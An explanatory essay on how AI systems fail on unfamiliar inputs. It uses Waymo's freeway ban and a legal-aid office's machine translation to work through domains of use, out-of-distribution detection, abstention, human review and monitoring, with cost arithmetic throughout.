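Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, carries passengers in driverless cars. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. Injury crashes are hard to hide, but the human figure depends on judgements about which drivers and roads are comparable. Those judgements would have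 to be badly wrong to account for the whole gap.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, gives the DMV's reasons. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers on Highway 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones" that had continued despite corrective measures.

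Waymo replied that nobody was hurt near the Highway 101 site and that its cars hit nothing there. It said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving and had stopped using freeways in its other markets to "evaluate our performance". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the second halt to freeway rides in 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

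KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that the ban covers the company's permits for both driverless testing and passenger service, so Waymo can't use empty cars on the state's freeways to show that a fix works. City rides continued at more than half a million a week. By November 30 the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to the motoring site Carscoops.

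The crash figure and the ban don't contradict each other. A car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, although it could easily have hit a road worker. An average can also hide poor driving in rare conditions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Waymo's cars had injury crashes at a tenth of the human rate on 99% of their miles and at eight times the human rate on the remaining 1%. Their overall rate would be

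0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 8 ≈ 0.18

of the human rate, which is 82% fewer crashes. Nothing suggests that the cars are that dangerous near roadworks, but the published average couldn't rule it out.

The incidents also don't prove that the cars are worse than people at staying out of closed lanes. Human drivers enter them too, and a fair comparison would need the number of incursions per mile for both. Unlike human drivers, though, the three cars near Burlingame run the same software, so their mistakes can coincide, like those of the legal-aid office's machine after a bad update.

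It is also unclear whether the closures were out-of-distribution. Roadworks are common, so Waymo's training data must contain many of them. The cars may have met a layout unlike any in that data, or they may be bad at a familiar task, as the legal-aid office's machine is at Pashto. The problem returned after Waymo's corrections, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Judging by the average or by the exception

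Someone choosing between a Waymo ride and an ordinary taxi across town has good reason to go by the average. A regulator has reason to look at the exceptions as well, since road crews didn't agree to the risk and gain nothing from the ride. But if the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, roadworks included, then a ban would make an injury slightly more likely on every freeway trip that moves to a human driver. The 82% figure doesn't show whether they are safer on freeways, because it covers all of Waymo's driving.

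California could handle freeway rides separately and keep the rest, because anyone can tell before a ride whether the route uses a freeway. The legal-aid office can do the same by sorting statements by language. The Thai clinics couldn't predict which photographs would fail, but the system identified them immediately, so the nurse knew that the patient needed another kind of help. The system was a success if judged by its accuracy on the photographs it accepted, but for patients whose photographs it refused, it mostly meant a longer journey.

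The Home Office is in the hardest position of the three. A bad summary reads much like a good one, and officials can tell them apart only by reading the transcript, which takes up the time the summary was meant to save. The department also does not know which applicants are most at risk. In the pilot, outcomes for the most common nationality were similar with and without the tool, but the numbers were too small to check every other group.

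## What engineers do about inputs the model was not trained for

Engineers can't train a model on every kind of input it might receive, so they spend much of their effort keeping unfamiliar inputs away from it and catching the mistakes it still makes. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 people who work with these systems to choose their five main problems with models in production. Nineteen chose silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong answer without warning, and 17 chose out-of-distribution data. A translation system that turns a Dari statement into fluent but wrong English has both problems. The participants came from contact networks and online groups, so the counts are only a rough guide to how people across the profession would answer.

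### Broaden the training data

The most direct remedy is to collect examples of the missing kinds of input and train on them. Corso and colleagues assessed more than 500 image models and found that extra training data raised the overall reliability score. Combining several models also raised it, and this works best when the models make different mistakes. Corso and colleagues cite two image models, each right about 76% of the time, whose combination was 7% more accurate.

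The usual obstacle to retraining is cost. Buying 10,000 Dari statements with human translations, at $100 each, would cost the legal-aid office $1 million. If the retrained machine then did as well in Dari as in Spanish, and each material error cost $5,000, it would save $49 a statement compared with a human translator, or $4,900 a month for 100 statements. The office would need 17 years to recover the money. A supplier with hundreds of such customers could recover it in weeks, so retraining is mostly a job for suppliers.

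### State a domain of use

The office can act sooner by limiting the inputs it gives the machine. A system's domain of use is the set of conditions it is approved for, and it should not run outside them. In *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, a guide for the US Department of Defense, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) tell evaluators to inform a model's operators of the conditions they tested, so that the operators know where to expect it to work.

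For the office's usual 900 Spanish and 100 Pashto statements, the choice of domain has a large effect on the monthly cost:

| Who translates | Price of translation | Expected material errors | Total cost, at $5,000 an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine for everything | $1,000 | 38 | $191,000 |
| Humans for everything | $100,000 | 10 | $150,000 |
| Machine for Spanish, humans for Pashto | $10,900 | 19 | $105,900 |

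The total cost fell by $85,100 between the first row and the last, but the model did not improve. The office narrowed the model's domain of use by no longer giving it Pashto statements. The model would still make material errors in a fifth of them.

The saving depends on sorting the statements correctly. Suppose that in the month with 800 Spanish, 100 Pashto and 100 Dari statements, the machine makes material errors in 40% of the Dari ones. If a clerk records a Dari statement as Pashto, it goes to a human translator, who sees the mistake at once, and the client loses a day or two. But if the intake form defaults to "Spanish" and the clerk forgets to change it, the statement goes to the machine, at an expected cost of $1 + 40% × $5,000 = $2,001, compared with $150 for a human translator. Using the machine for Spanish saves $39,200 that month, and 22 such mistakes would eliminate the saving.

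The sorting could become more dangerous if the office bought a machine that handled Pashto well and gave it the Pashto statements too, because Dari statements recorded as Pashto would no longer reach a person. The safest rule is to give the machine only statements that somebody has positively identified as being in an approved language, and to send everything else to a person.

### Test on named changes

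To widen the domain again, an office needs evidence about each new condition. Brown and colleagues recommend testing a model on slightly corrupted inputs and, separately, on data from a shifted distribution. They look for "graceful degradation", a gradual fall in performance as the inputs become less familiar. They also want an independent evaluator to keep the test data from the developers.

For the office, the named changes might be handwritten pages, dictated statements and clients who speak Spanish as a second language. The machine is worth using only where its error rate is below about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of finding no material errors in 100 statements would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The office would therefore need to test at least about 100 statements, and find no material errors, to justify adding a condition to the domain. A human translation for comparison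 costs $100 a statement, so testing each condition costs about $10,000.

Free software can generate some kinds of tests, but much of it is no longer actively developed. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, an August 2026 study, examined 28 such tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. On January 21, 2026, five were active, 22 had received no changes to their main code for 180 days, and the owner of one had closed it to changes. The study estimates that half of all tools go 180 days without such changes within about 3.4 years. Popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was active. CleverHans, a well-known library for simulating attacks, had more than 6,400 stars from GitHub users but was inactive.

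An inactive tool may still work well, especially if it is small and finished. But it could stop running when the software around it changes, or it could test only for old attacks. Most of the 28 tools deal with attacks and few support language models, so they wouldn't be much help to an office worried about a new dialect.

### Detect unfamiliar inputs

Even a careful domain of use relies on somebody noticing that an input falls outside it. A program can try to do this automatically. Abdelkader and colleagues describe the usual starting point, which uses the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each possible answer k a score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

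probability of answer k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

The detector flags an input as unfamiliar if the highest of these probabilities is below a threshold. This assumes that a model will be more confident about inputs like those it was trained on.

Suppose the office replaces its clerk with a program that labels each statement as Spanish or Pashto, and sets the threshold at 0.90.

| Statement | Spanish score | Pashto score | Highest probability | Result |
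|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Spanish | 4 | 0 | 0.98 | Accepted as Spanish |
| Badly garbled scan | 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 | Flagged |
| Dari | 0 | 5 | 0.99 | Accepted as Pashto |

The method works on the garbled scan but fails on Dari, because the probabilities only compare the answers the program can give. Dari looks far more like Pashto than like Spanish, so the program gives Pashto a probability close to 1, and raising the threshold to 0.98 wouldn't change the result.

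A higher threshold also causes more false alarms. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. In an ordinary month, the office would then wrongly flag about 45 of its 900 Spanish statements, and having people translate them would cost an extra $2,205. That may be a fair price, but the office can't tell how many unfamiliar statements it is catching unless it has some to test with.

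Better detectors exist, but none can work in every setting. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions, no method trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar data, even as its training data grows. This holds for any family of models that can either accept or flag inputs.

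One reason is overlap. Imagine a one-line note that could equally be Pashto or Dari, and a detector that must either accept it as familiar or flag it. Let α be the share of such notes that are really Dari. Accepting them all is wrong in a share α of cases, and flagging them all is wrong in a share 1 − α. The best choice therefore has an error rate of

min(α, 1 − α)

The detector should accept the notes if α is 10% and flag them if it is 90%. But the training data contain only Pashto and would be the same in both cases, so adding more Pashto examples doesn't help estimate α.

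Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. They also found conditions under which it is learnable, and expect it to work for images whose content and style differ clearly from the training pictures. They advise designing different detectors for different situations. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) reached similar conclusions for the measures researchers commonly use to score detectors.

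Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the impossible cases become possible under a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability. Roughly, uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every problem, while non-uniform learnability lets the size vary from problem to problem. An engineer with a fixed amount of data still can't tell from this result whether it is enough. They also observe that detection works reasonably well in practice. The theorems rule out a universal detector, but a narrow one can still be useful for changes that somebody has tested.

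### Let the model abstain

A model can also abstain on a difficult input of a familiar kind, giving no answer and passing the case to a person or another procedure. If an error costs $5,000, the office should use the machine only for statements on which the machine has at least a 97% chance of avoiding a material error. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites Chow (1970) for the general rule that it is optimal to answer only when the chance of being right is above a threshold set by the costs.

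Researchers call this selective prediction, or selective classification, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017). Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and the relevant error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose the office's machine reports its confidence, its 100 least confident Spanish translations contain 10 of the month's 18 errors, and the next 100 contain two.

| What the machine translates | Coverage | Error rate among those | Total monthly cost |
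|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 3.8% | $191,000 |
| All the Spanish | 90% | 2.0% | $105,900 |
| Spanish without the 100 least confident | 80% | 1.0% | $70,800 |
| Spanish without the 200 least confident | 70% | 0.9% | $75,700 |

The error rate keeps falling as coverage shrinks, but the cost starts to rise again. The second hundred statements have an error rate of only 2%, so paying people to translate them costs more than it saves. A supplier may achieve the very low error rate it advertises by leaving much of the work to somebody else, as the Thai clinics found when their system refused a fifth of its photographs.

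All this assumes that low confidence goes with mistakes. For language models, the evidence is mixed.

One difficulty is that developers have rewarded guessing. Most tests give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, so a model that guesses does better. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). They tested this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering nothing. Those penalties are well below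 the office's, which its costs put at about 33.

A simple check is to have the model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. When each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1 that the question didn't mention, this check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. It also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the model without the check.

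Small models respond even less to a stated threshold. In Moon's tests of 12 versions of four openly available models, the prompt's wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

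An engineer can instead apply a threshold to the model's confidence outside the model. This gave Moon better results at a threshold of 50%, as long as the confidence had been calibrated on the questions used for scoring. When Moon calibrated the confidence on one set of questions and applied it to another, this method did worse at a threshold of 75% than adding the "I abstain" line. A threshold tuned on familiar inputs can therefore fail on unfamiliar ones, which are the inputs the office most needs it for.

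The wording of a request also affects how models handle unfamiliar inputs. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Six widely used small models treated these as real in 16.2% of answers when asked whether they existed, and in 33.4% when asked what they meant. Across all questions, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their apparent caution was indiscriminate. If translation works similarly, "Which language is this?" is a safer first request than "Translate this Pashto statement".

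*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models would abstain from answering questions with missing information, false premises and similar faults. Larger models were hardly any better at this, and training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often did not abstain even when they had internal signs that a problem had no solution.

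The best models have since become much better at declining factual questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from October 2026, reports wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. A model with that rate that got half the questions right would answer 2% of all the questions wrongly. A model that refused everything would score 0%, so a buyer also has to look at accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. None of these tests measures whether a model will decline to translate a statement in a dialect it handles badly.

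### Have a person check

Organisations often answer worries about AI by promising that a person will review the output. For translation, this helps only if the reviewer can read the original text.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. They saw four of her messages in Spanish with an English translation, rated each translation, and chose which of two photographs matched the message. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors. In one, the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages" became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

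Visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings, and those with no Spanish noticed neither. When an error pointed to the wrong photograph, visitors with little or no Spanish chose that photograph more often. An earlier pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), likewise found that users reacted more strongly to clumsy wording than to wrong meaning.

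Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, and each saw one of three kinds of error, so about 21 saw each kind. They might have noticed some errors slightly more often without the study detecting the difference. They were also untrained and doing a quick task with nothing at stake. A caseworker who has talked to the client could catch a wrong year of arrest without knowing any Spanish. She would be much less likely to catch "we" in place of "I" if the statement is the first account she has seen.

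A check is worth paying for if

share of errors caught × error rate × C > price of the check

Suppose a check costs $20. A bilingual reviewer who catches 80% of the machine's Spanish errors prevents $80 of expected harm per statement, which is more than the check costs. A reviewer who reads only English and catches 5% prevents $5, so the office would lose $15 per statement while believing it had solved the problem.

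Even with good review, a poor machine translation may not be worth using. If the bilingual reviewer also caught 80% of the errors in Pashto, 4% of the statements would still contain an error. The machine, the check and the remaining errors would cost $221 a statement, compared with $150 for a human translator.

### Recover from failed translations

Software can catch some failures before anyone reads the result. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a working system that translates long documents with language models from several providers. The system holds back the first 64 characters and checks that the model hasn't started to repeat its instructions or the original text. When the translation ends, it checks for untranslated passages and large omissions. If the connection breaks partway through, it keeps the complete paragraphs and some complete sentences, then sends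 the rest to another model. If every model fails, it uses ordinary machine translation and labels the result.

Yu added the omission check after a model received 30 paragraphs and returned one, in fluent prose. The system accepted the output because it wasn't empty, and the saved translation had 600 paragraphs where the original had 629. The system now rejects a translation of a long enough passage if it both keeps fewer than 70% of the paragraphs and is less than 15% as long as the original. A translation that dropped half the paragraphs and half the text would still pass.

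The published code passes all 38 of its tests, but Yu wrote the test cases to exercise the rules, so the results don't measure how often the checks catch real failures. The study didn't measure translation quality, and the system mainly handles informal and literary text, so its performance on legal documents is unknown. The system could keep the office from filing a statement with its last page missing, but none of its checks would catch a changed pronoun.

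### Monitor and retrain

Conditions can change after launch, so someone has to keep checking the model. In the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, 19 of the 30 practitioners said they rely on user feedback to learn that a model isn't working properly, and 16 use monitoring tools. User feedback works well for a search engine, whose users can see when the results are bad, but it is a weak safeguard for translation. The museum visitors who most needed the English were the least able to tell when it was wrong.

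A better method is to have a translator check a random sample. Suppose the office checks 50 of the machine's Spanish statements each month and investigates if four or more contain a material error. While the true error rate stays at 2%, false alarms will occur in about 2% of months. If the rate jumps to 10%, the office has a 75% chance of catching it in any given month. But if the rate rises only to 4%, which is enough to make human translators the better choice, the chance is 14%, and the office will probably take several months to notice. It can shorten the delay by adding up the results over time or checking more statements.

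When a model's behaviour changes, 21 of the 30 practitioners would retrain it, 17 would send an alert and 10 would replace it. One suggested undoing the change, which is sensible for a software update but impossible for a new group of clients. Retraining needs correct answers for the new inputs, so for Dari it again involves the cost of the 10,000 translations. The retrained model also needs new tests before the office uses it again. In the meantime, the office can narrow the domain of use the same day.
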